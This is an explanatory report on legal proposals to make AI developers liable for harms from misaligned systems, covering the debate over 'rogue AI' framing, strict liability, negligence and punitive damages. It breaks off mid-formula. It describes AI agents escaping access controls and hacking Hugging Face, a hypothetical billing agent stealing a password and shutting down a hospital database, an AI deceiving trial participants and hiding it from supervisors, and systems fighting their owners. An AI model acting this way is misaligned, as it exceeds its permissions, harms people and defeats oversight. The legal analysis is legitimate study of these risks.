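# Developer liability and duty-of-care proposals motivated by AI misalignment

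## The claim that talk of uncontrollable AI excuses its makers, and the law needed to test it

Developer liability is a company's legal obligation to pay for harm caused by an AI system it built. Most of the rules are old ones from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which courts apply to software as they do to lorries and swimming pools. Since at least 2022, people who worry about misalignment have also proposed stricter rules for AI. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims or using means that its developers and users did not intend. The proposals would make companies pay when misaligned systems do damage, or put them under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

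Some critics object to control framing, the habit of describing AI danger mainly as the problem of keeping a capable system under human control. They argue that this framing leaves out the people who built the system, and so lets AI companies escape responsibility for the harms of AI. This report calls that argument the exoneration claim. Because it is a claim about consequences, it can be checked against briefs and bills from the people the critics accuse.

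### How critics have put the claim since 2017

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) made an early academic version of this complaint in *Reframing AI Discourse*. They coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for talk about AI that leaves out the people involved and their decisions, including which research to fund, what hardware to connect, where to install the system and who watches it. They mainly criticized futurist writing. Steve Omohundro, for example, had imagined a chess robot that kills the person trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal of playing chess counts against murder. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that a chess robot can kill only if somebody gave it the sensors, the arm and the instructions to use them, and that a designer who knowingly did so and deployed it among chess players would be irresponsible.

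Johnson and Verdicchio made the same argument against Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 had described a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine did. His example was the AIBO, a robot dog, which might discover that galloping saves its battery and then run into a small child. He thought nobody would be at fault because the injury was unforeseeable. Johnson and Verdicchio thought that whoever gave the robot legs to gallop with and a goal of saving power should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. They wrote that releasing a machine that can harm people "is a human act" and that the people who release it are responsible for what follows.

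Later events have weakened one part of this argument, Johnson and Verdicchio's reassurance that there were limits to what a machine could unpredictably do. They remarked that Microsoft's Twitter bot, which had picked up racial slurs from users, had not learned new actions such as getting into internet banking. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test (programs that receive a goal and tools and choose their own steps) had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The conclusion about responsibility does not depend on the premise about predictability, because a developer who runs a system without being able to say what it will do has made a larger decision than the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner.

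The claim reached a wider public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru and the other researchers who wrote the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" replied on 31 March in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023). They wrote that language that inflates what automated systems can do and treats them as persons "misattributes agency", and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to be accountable for their products' outputs.

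Their statement also complained that the letter ignored exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. This is a separate complaint about which harms get attention. It could be right even if talk of uncontrollable AI did not excuse its makers, and a law that makes developers pay for catastrophes would do little to address it.

Critics made this claim about a real incident in 2026, after OpenAI announced that two of its most capable models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The press took up the wording, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called OpenAI's account a "convenient framing" that credits the models with autonomy or intent they lack, so that the company can "absolve themselves of any responsibility" for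 skipping basic engineering. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, summarized the message in Straight Arrow News's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." A commentator at the law and security publication Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI described models too capable to contain when it could have described negligence or a badly configured test environment, so its apology also served as an advertisement. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the phrase "going rogue" convenient for technology companies, and Senator Josh Hawley made a similar complaint.

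The claim has some merit. Wood reports in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* that OpenAI had relaxed some of its normal cybersecurity safeguards for the evaluation. Calling the AI "rogue" obscures that choice.

Johnson and Verdicchio criticised futurists and the 2023 statement criticised campaigners, whereas Khlaaf and Klingebiel criticised a company's account of its own accident. The Future of Life Institute's legal proposals are good evidence about the institute itself, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI gains from a press release.

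### Four claims that go by one name

The claim that talk of uncontrollable AI excuses its makers has logical, legal, political and psychological versions, and evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another.

The logical version of the claim is that if a system is hard to control, its maker is blameless. Few critics put it so baldly, and Matthias's responsibility gap is the nearest thing to an argument for it. Because the claim is about what follows from what, one consistent counterexample would refute it. A written proposal that holds developers liable because advanced AI is hard to control would be enough, even if no legislature ever read it. The Future of Life Institute (2024) made such a proposal in its recommendations to the US Senate. It asked for liability without fault for the most advanced general-purpose systems because they pose "risks that cannot be anticipated", which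 reasonable care therefore cannot remove. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also wrote into a model bill the finding that "AI models cannot bear legal responsibility" and that every catastrophic harm from a model follows from the decisions of those who designed, trained and released it. This finding closely resembles the 2023 statement's sentence about artifacts and builders, although the two texts come from different camps.

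The legal version of the claim is that a company can plead the autonomy defence, that the AI system caused the harm by acting on its own, and so pay less or nothing. The relevant evidence would be pleadings, judgments, settlements and enacted statutes. A model bill binds nobody and shows only what its drafters feared or wanted. California has enacted a statute, AB 316, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes that defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault under the statute.

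The autonomy defence probably has more force in criminal law than in tort. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally or knowingly enter a protected computer without authorisation, and a company whose agents did so can answer that it didn't know. Common Dreams calls this a potential loophole. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Washington panel in October 2026 warned against presuming criminal intent in a developer because its agent did something unlawful. Some criminal statutes also cover recklessness, however, and tort claims for carelessness don't require a guilty mind. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said lawyers are coming for the company rather than the model.

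A liability proposal is stronger evidence on the political question of whether control framing steers lawmakers away from putting duties on firms. It shows that at least some people who use that framing asked for such duties, and it shows this more convincingly if they spent money and lost allies trying to get them. It cannot show how the framing affected lawmakers. That requires the history of each bill, including who drafted it, who lobbied against it and with what arguments, and what was left at the end. If a bill dies under industry pressure, its sponsors' fight with the companies weakens the case of critics who say control framing excuses developers, but the failure of years of warnings to produce a duty helps that case a little. The strongest evidence for the critics would be a company citing the unpredictability of its own models as a reason to be spared liability. According to the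 summary published with McCabe's article, *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, companies warn that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign. The article itself, though, is about an "unlikely coalition" that wants AI companies to be legally responsible when their systems go rogue, so McCabe's description of the demand for liability uses the very phrase that is supposed to excuse the companies.

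The remaining question is whether describing an AI system as an agent with a will of its own makes people blame the machine more and the company less. People who hold the control view have given critics examples of such language. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from superintelligent AI, told a reporter for The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the systems in the Hugging Face attack had committed crimes "on their own initiative", and he called the episode "GPT's first felony". Draft statutes can't answer the question, because people who read the headlines generally don't read the bills. Answering it requires describing one incident in several ways to comparable groups and asking each whom they blame, as researchers have begun to do in experiments. Critics sometimes overlook that a reader could blame the model more without blaming OpenAI any less, so the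 experiments need to measure blame for each.

### What the people under criticism were proposing

On 12 April 2023, twelve days after the Stochastic Parrots researchers published their statement, the Future of Life Institute issued *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for legislators. The fourth of its seven recommendations is to "establish liability for AI-caused harm". The institute had addressed liability before this criticism, in its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022), which dates from 29 November 2022, four months before the pause letter.

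The brief begins its case for liability with the kind of framing the critics dislike. It says that AI systems can behave in ways their developers do not understand well, adapt after sale, and develop unanticipated behaviour by interacting with other AI systems. It then asks whether a harmful decision is the fault of the developer, the deployer, the owner, the end-user "or the AI system itself". Its recommendation, however, leaves out the AI system and holds developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems likely to serve critical functions, strictly liable "at a minimum" for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. They would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If a developer explicitly or implicitly authorised a deployment that did harm, the brief recommends that developer and deployer be jointly and severally liable, so that a victim can collect the whole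 sum from either and the two can then divide it between themselves.

The brief is clear enough about who should pay, but inconsistent about the standard of liability. It says liability should impose a cost on firms for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which implies a fault standard, but in the next paragraph it asks for a rule under which diligence is no excuse.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who also hold the control view, wrote about liability in 2023 too, and their wording is more revealing because they later changed it. Their paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* warned that humans might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It also compared AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs and leave society to deal with the consequences. It said regulators should hold frontier developers, the companies that train the most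 capable general models, accountable for harms "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented".

A defence lawyer could use that to argue that if nobody can foresee what these systems will do, a developer might escape liability for the very harms that most worried the paper's signatories. The claim that talk of uncontrollable AI excuses its makers is therefore nearly true here, even though the paper calls for accountability.

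*Science* published a revised version in May 2024, under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It keeps the phrase about harms that developers can foresee and prevent, and adds that these include harms that "foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict". With this addition, a developer need only have foreseen that deploying an unpredictable system would sooner or later hurt someone, not the particular act that caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues also proposed that developers carry the burden of showing that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, and that governments hold them liable if their safety claims later prove false. This falls short of strict liability, because "foreseen and prevented" still belongs to the law of fault, but it makes a system's unpredictability part of the case against its developer rather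 than an excuse.

Together, these texts refute the logical version of the claim. They are evidence against the political version only to the extent that proposals can be, and they do not address the courts or the public.

### An AI agent in a hospital

A hypothetical accident can illustrate what the proposals would change. Suppose a hospital licenses an AI agent to clear a backlog of billing records. When an access control blocks it, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it, and shuts down a database to speed up its own work. The database also holds the medication orders. The staff work from paper for two days, the hospital loses $5 million, and a nurse gives one patient a dangerous dose. Nobody told the agent to use the password or shut down the database. The hospital and the patient both want the developer to pay.

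Their most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Keith, a claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone has been physically injured, as the patient has. Courts are more reluctant to find one for purely financial loss, such as the hospital's. The hospital also has a problem that the patient does not, because it signed a contract with the developer. The Future of Life Institute says in its model bill that frontier developers routinely use business-to-business contracts to shift liability to the firms that deploy their models.

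Most of the dispute would be over breach, meaning whether the developer did what a reasonable company would have done. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* mentions two precautions frontier companies can take, testing models for dangerous capabilities and installing safeguards against misuse. Other relevant questions here are whether the developer had checked what the agent does when it finds a password, and whether it had warned the hospital to restrict the agent's permissions. According to a Lawfare guide to AI negligence, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. However, the company holds the evidence of what it did. In a one-page summary of its bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when design, training and safety choices are known only inside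 a few laboratories. That is too strong for the United States, where a plaintiff can compel the other side to produce documents once a lawsuit is under way, although the phrase fairly describes the cost and the difficulty a patient's lawyer would have in working out what a training log means.

To prove causation, the patient must show that the precaution would have prevented the injury. The developer will blame the hospital, which left a password in an old file and gave a billing tool a route to its medication system. Loris Degioanni, the founder of a cybersecurity company, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, credentials, tools or access that a human gives it. Here the developer and the hospital both gave the agent some of these, and under comparative fault a court can divide the loss between them.

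The parties will also dispute foreseeability. A negligent defendant is liable for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have expected, and courts mostly don't require that the exact chain of events was foreseeable. The developer will say that no one predicted a billing agent would search for passwords, and the patient will reply that agents getting past access blocks in pursuit of a goal had been in the news for months.

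Describing AI as hard to control can both hurt and help its developer in court. Every published warning that AI systems may pursue goals by unintended means makes the harm more foreseeable, which counts against the developer. But if nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably safe, the developer can argue that it took every precaution known to the field and so did not breach its duty. The legal version of the exoneration claim is most plausible here. The patient can answer that the reasonable precaution was to withhold the agent from hospitals or to sell it with fewer powers, and Bengio and colleagues' 2024 wording supports that answer. Still, it is much harder to persuade a jury that a company should not have sold its main product than that it should have tested for a known fault.

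Strict liability removes this argument because the patient no longer has to prove breach. The patient still has to prove that the agent caused the injury, but the developer pays the same damages however long it tested the agent. The common law already applies such a rule to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that stay highly risky despite care. The Lawfare guide gives keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as examples. It is doubtful that a court would treat a hospital's billing agent as abnormally dangerous. Whether training a frontier model qualifies is an open question, which is why some campaigners want legislatures to settle it. The patient could also sue under product liability if the agent counts as a product and had a defect or inadequate warnings, but proving a defect can involve much of the same difficulty as proving carelessness.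 The usual objection to strict liability is that it makes careful firms pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Its defenders accept this, but reply that the firm that profits from a risky activity should bear the losses because it alone decides how much of the activity to undertake.

If the patient wins, the court awards compensatory damages to cover losses such as treatment, lost earnings and pain. It can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. Courts ordinarily reserve these for conduct much worse than a careless mistake, such as a developer releasing the agent after seeing it use stolen passwords in testing.

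### When the harm is larger than the firm

Tort law has two purposes here, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) cited both in support of AI liability, writing that people should receive compensation for harm and that liability changes producers' incentives. The incentive depends on the compensation, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens as the damage grows beyond what the company could pay.

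Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of some harm by Δ*p*, and the harm would cost its victims *H*. The precaution is worth buying for society when *c* is less than Δ*p* × *H*. The firm can never pay out more than the amount it has, *W*, so if it is motivated only by money, it buys the precaution only when *c* is less than Δ*p* multiplied by the smaller of *H* and *W*. In the hospital case the two tests give the same answer, because any large developer can pay a few million dollars.

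A catastrophe can cause far more harm than an AI developer could pay for. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggest that someone might use an AI system to spread an even more destructive virus. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion on a safety measure that lowers the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure would save the public $16 billion in expected harm, but it would save the firm only $500 million in expected liability. That is half the measure's cost, so a firm concerned only with its own finances would not adopt it. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Strict liability and punitive damages awarded after the disaster would not help, because both would add to damages the firm already could not pay.

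One response, proposed at Lawfare out of worry that AI systems may remain "opaque and potentially misaligned", is to make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay. The scheme is modeled on the state associations that cover the policyholders of failed insurers. Each firm would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals. Careful firms would end up paying for careless ones, which is intended but is also the obvious objection to the scheme. Pooling raises *W* from one company's worth to an industry's, but this is still a limit. The worst outcomes that Bengio and colleagues describe, up to human extinction, would exceed any limit and leave no court to collect damages.

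## Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability in training and deploying advanced AI

Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro University in New York, wrote a long legal argument for strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute asked for in a few paragraphs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims could recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. He also proposed punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure.

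### How a climate lawyer came to the subject

Weil worked on climate law and argued for a carbon tax before he turned to AI. He told Filan on the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that he had long had loose ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping movements in which many people worry about extinction from AI. He had known about the problem for over a decade but left it to engineers because he couldn't see what a lawyer would contribute. In the summer of 2023 he took a fellowship where he was the only lawyer among some fifteen to twenty fellows and had an AI researcher as his mentor. The paper came out in January 2024.

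People in AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what its makers intend. Weil wants liability for misalignment to act as a larger "misalignment tax". His stock example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Weil thinks the drug company and the developer should pay the injured participants even though nobody at either company wanted this to happen.

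He also had a tactical motive. He mentioned to Filan the accusation that AI safety is a ploy by big technology companies to avoid competition, and said that proposals clearly against those companies' interests were useful to have, "at least rhetorically". Despite that remark, his work with legislators makes it hard to believe that the proposal was only for show. By the time of the interview he was already talking to state legislators, many of whom were afraid of crossing the technology lobby. Two years later Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would defend liability as the central pillar of AI governance, and said he regularly consults with legislators.

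### Why a careful developer can still take too much risk

Weil begins with the risk that an AI system injures someone other than its buyer. The system's price reflects what the customer gains and what the company spends, but not this risk, which economists call an externality. For carbon dioxide, economists usually recommend a tax, because every ton does the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Weil thinks AI differs on both points. No one can measure in advance how dangerous a given model is, so a tax would have no reliable basis, but after an accident the victim can usually identify the system that caused it and sue.

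Weil gave Filan the extreme example of a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected loss is $80 billion. The company would therefore profit from a bet that is bad for the world. This calculation omits any public benefit from the product beyond what the company can charge for, and if that benefit exceeded $30 billion, the bet would be good for the world too. Weil's opponents later emphasized this omission. Weil leaves extinction to the punitive scheme, because strict liability on its own deals with harms that a company can afford to pay for.

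Weil's main claim is that ordinary negligence law won't deal with the risks of advanced AI, though it ought to. *Your AI Breaks It?*, his essay for general readers, explains why using a car accident. If Weil runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether he needed such a heavy vehicle. Similarly, a court would examine how a developer tested its AI model but would probably not consider whether the company should have built that kind of model at all.

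Within this narrow inquiry, the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil accepts that a plaintiff could win if, say, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used some standard safeguard and Meta did not. But with alignment unsolved, there may be no such precaution to identify. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, Weil imagined that the company put the model through all the usual training and testing, and that someone then got around its safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam. He thought OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

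Product liability doesn't help much, in Weil's view, although lawyers often describe it as strict. It is truly strict for manufacturing defects, where one item comes out different from the others, but a misaligned model's flaw is almost always in its design. For design defects, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which brings back the question that the plaintiff couldn't answer. Product liability also requires a commercial sale, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally.

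Strict liability can change how a developer responds when a new agent fails a safety test just before launch. Weil told Filan that the possible responses range from a quick round of extra training that removes only the behaviour the testers noticed to waiting until researchers have better tools for inspecting models. Suppose the quick fix costs $1 million and leaves a 10 per cent chance of $500 million in damage, while waiting costs $20 million and leaves a 2 per cent chance of the same damage. If courts accept the quick fix as reasonable care, the developer spends $1 million and third parties bear an expected loss of $50 million. Under strict liability, the quick fix would cost the developer $51 million in expectation and waiting would cost it $30 million, so it would wait.

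A judge who applied a cost-benefit test to the launch date itself would reach the same result through negligence, since an extra $19 million prevents $40 million of expected harm. Weil's argument therefore depends on his claim that courts rarely apply the test to that decision. He also thinks strict liability gives companies a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. A developer has no such reason if it can escape liability by following established practice.

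Like the Future of Life Institute, Weil wants strict liability because advanced AI is hard to control. If engineers knew how to make it safe, negligence law would be enough in most cases. He asks courts to apply strict liability to training and deploying systems with "unpredictable capabilities, uncontrollable goals", the kind of language that critics say lets companies avoid responsibility. Under his rule, a company that blamed an accident on a model it couldn't control would be giving the plaintiff evidence that strict liability applies.

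### Is training an AI system like blasting?

American judges take the test for abnormally dangerous activities largely from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes. Under the second Restatement, of 1977, they weigh six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm
- how great the harm would probably be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
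- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The third Restatement (2010) requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

Weil's case is strongest on reasonable care, because he can cite the state of alignment research as evidence that care can't eliminate the risk. To show severity, a plaintiff could cite a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Likelihood is harder to show, and Weil conceded to Filan that the classification would require an understanding of AI risk that courts "have not currently been persuaded of". Location,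 which matters a good deal for dynamite, hardly matters for software. The third Restatement's reference to physical harm would again favour the patient over the hospital in the hospital example.

Common usage is a serious obstacle because, under the third Restatement, an activity in common usage cannot qualify as abnormally dangerous. Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that building advanced AI will become harder to call uncommon as more developers around the world build models with dangerous capabilities. Training frontier models could count as common usage even though only a handful of companies do it. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as common usage even where a single company runs them, because they reach nearly every home, and AI services may soon be just as widespread. Much depends on whether a judge describes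 the activity as using a chatbot, which is common, or training a frontier model, which is still rare.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, raises a second difficulty. Courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things and refused to extend it to those who sell them. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, an Oregon court stressed that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. This is a good objection in cases of misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to build a weapon, which also worries Weil. It has less force in cases of misalignment, where the danger comes from the system itself. The hospital's billing agent, for example, did damage that no user asked for.

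If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, Weil would have the court decide which of those steps were abnormally dangerous. The companies that took those steps would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if negligent.

Even then, a developer could argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Strict liability covers only foreseeable harm, and a misaligned system will almost certainly cause harm in a way that nobody predicted in detail. Weil thinks courts should define the harm broadly. He told Filan that harm from misalignment is plainly foreseeable because people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talk about it. The rule that only the general type of harm must be foreseeable supports this approach, but courts have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a type. Weil admitted that he could not name a single change to precedent that would settle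 the matter.

### Courts or legislatures

The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so one persuaded court could adopt Weil's rule without a statute. He calls this a fairly modest step in legal terms, though he doesn't expect judges to take it unprompted. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar forecast in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* in August 2026. He said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. His condition matches the sixth factor in the second Restatement. The third Restatement doesn't make social value a separate requirement, but a judge who thinks AI is useful could still refuse to impose strict liability on the ground of common usage.

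Weil had conceded most of this two years earlier, so he and Calo disagree less about what judges will do than about what negligence law can achieve. Calo thinks it can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. But Weil had already argued in 2024 that although negligence law can get companies to adopt the industry's established safety practices, those practices may not be good enough for a problem that nobody has solved.

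A statute would avoid the argument about factors, because a legislature can declare that certain AI development is abnormally dangerous, and safety groups have since drafted bills that do so. It would also come sooner. A judge can rule only after someone has been hurt and has sued, but Weil's proposal depends on developers expecting liability when they decide whether to launch. He acknowledged to Filan that the odds were poor, because legislatures almost never make it easier to sue and tort reform nearly always makes it harder. He suggested a ballot initiative in California. He also hoped that if lawmakers ever considered banning advanced models, making companies pay for the harm they cause would look moderate by comparison.

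### Centrepiece or gap-filler

By 2024 strict liability had a following, and some opponents, among people who worry about AI catastrophe. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the idea from inside that community. It lists supporters including the Future of Life Institute and the Legal Priorities Project, which had recommended strict liability when someone maliciously uses a stolen or openly published model.

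Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should have an important but secondary role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024) replied there, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that liability should come first and that other policies should fill its gaps.

They differed mainly over who can be expected to know what makes an AI system safe. A regulator has to estimate the danger in advance and decide what companies must do about it. Under a liability rule, the government doesn't have to know the right precaution, because it leaves companies to find one and charges them if they fail. Weil thinks companies know more than any agency could, but he doubts that even they know enough, which he sees as another reason not to rely on a written set of required precautions. He doesn't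 object to adding such rules, provided the statute expressly says that they don't displace tort claims.

Weil's opponents pointed out that some developers might not believe in the danger and would proceed despite the legal threat. In response, he proposed compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't convince an insurer that its system was safe, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, couldn't deploy it. This is sensible, but it concedes part of his position, because someone in government would have to decide, before any accident, how much harm each system might do. Weil calls the proposal "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

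They also disagreed about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. The three authors suggested that it might be a good model for AI. Weil thought a cap made sense only if the purpose of liability was to compensate victims. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so regulators can require them to do it, and the cap does little damage to safety. No one yet knows how to control advanced AI well enough to tell regulators what to require, and Weil treats that as a reason for developers to bear more of the loss.

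Weil admits that liability can't address every risk. If Meta published a model, rivals learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that hurt someone, no court would make Meta pay, even though Meta had raised the risk. A government that took over the AI companies would probably not let people sue it, and wouldn't respond to damages as a business does. He would accept direct regulation for problems like these, so the two sides overlap. Both want to put legal duties on developers, and neither regards an uncontrollable model as an excuse.

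### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan returned to the subject in 2026 with an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He finds the theoretical arguments for misalignment compelling but still prefers negligence to strict liability. His main reason is that developers capture only part of the good their models do, which Weil's calculation leaves out. If developers have to pay for all of the harm, they will hold back things that benefit the public. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses his new skills to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the theft merely because its model taught programming well.

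Weil had already proposed that governments subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy wouldn't change what a company decides about particular answers. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses accurate information about medicine doses to harm himself, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however large its grants. This argument is convincing for information and for tools that people can misuse. It is less convincing for an agent that steals a password to finish its work faster, because the public gains little from that behaviour. However, strict liability for such behaviour could still discourage companies from releasing useful agents.

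Ramakrishnan moves partway toward Weil's position on clear malfunctions. He would let a jury infer carelessness solely from the fact that a model did something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without inspecting its software.

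This would spare victims much of the trouble of naming a missing precaution, but it wouldn't close Weil's gap completely. Ramakrishnan reasons that a glaring malfunction strongly suggests either that the developer omitted a measure that would have revealed the risk, or that it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But with alignment unsolved, the developer could also have done everything anyone knew how to do, and the model could have passed every test. A developer that could prove this would owe nothing under Ramakrishnan's rule and full compensation under Weil's.

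A plaintiff who must prove negligence has a reason to investigate what the company did, which is an advantage over strict liability that should interest critics of control framing. After the teenager Adam Raine killed himself, his family sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had rushed the product out over the objections of its own safety staff. Under strict liability, they would have less need to look for evidence of how the company acted. A negligence trial is therefore better suited to exposing the kind of engineering failure that Heidy Khlaaf saw behind the Hugging Face attack.

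Ramakrishnan doesn't think either kind of liability is enough. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate its own models too closely, because a jury may see what it finds. Society depends on these same companies to discover the risks, so he wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that the companies investigate.

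## Punitive damages for AI risks too large to insure

Strict liability doesn't help with losses larger than a developer can pay. Weil told Filan that he calls such losses "practically non-compensable", a term he also uses for human extinction and any disaster that would stop the courts from working.

Insurance only slightly raises the limit on what a developer can pay. Weil estimated that existing policies cover at most about $10 billion, or roughly a thousand deaths at the value American regulators place on a life. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* says insurers don't cover AI catastrophes because a fast-moving new technology lacks the stable record of past losses they need to set a price, and because a single event could exceed the capital of any one insurer.

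Some proposals deal with risks too large to insure by making the developer pay after a smaller accident of the same kind. Others would make it pay before it trains the model.

### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson published an early version of the idea in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it. For this to happen, Hanson wrote, a system working on its own improvement must find a huge, secret advance that helps with almost every task. It must also become an agent, and its values must change radically, without its owners noticing anything until it can hide its plans or resist its owners. Hanson was less worried about this than some people were, and he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low.

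Hanson argued that because the scenario is so specific, there should be many near misses for every complete disaster. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners without then being able to do much. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, the precautions they took against them would also make the full disaster less likely. He wanted this liability to be strict, as it is for dynamite and pet tigers, because nobody can say how much care is enough. He would also require insurance.

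His formula for the damages is:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum and *F* a multiplier greater than one, and whoever adopts the policy chooses both. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
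- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

If *M* were $5 million and *F* were 3, a system that did $5 million of damage would cost its owner $90 million with two conditions present and about $66 billion with all eight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said he could imagine the proposal helping if it were enforced worldwide. In a reply also titled *Foom Liability*, the writer at first took the proposal for a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence. He later came to prefer it to a pause, and wanted the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

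Weil finds Hanson's formula arbitrary. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil told Filan that several of the conditions are matters of degree, so a court would still have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" qualified. He also did not see why all eight conditions should count equally. These objections are fair, but a developer could estimate what it would owe much more easily under Hanson's formula than under the one Weil proposed instead.

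### Weil's formula

Weil wants the damages a company expects to pay to roughly equal the harm it expects to cause. Nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so he would have courts add the uncollectable amount to the damages in near misses. In an August 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he called this the only way to make developers bear the cost of uninsurable risks.

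He gave the details in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post addressed to the researchers he hoped would help estimate the numbers. The punitive damages for one plaintiff, *S*, are:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

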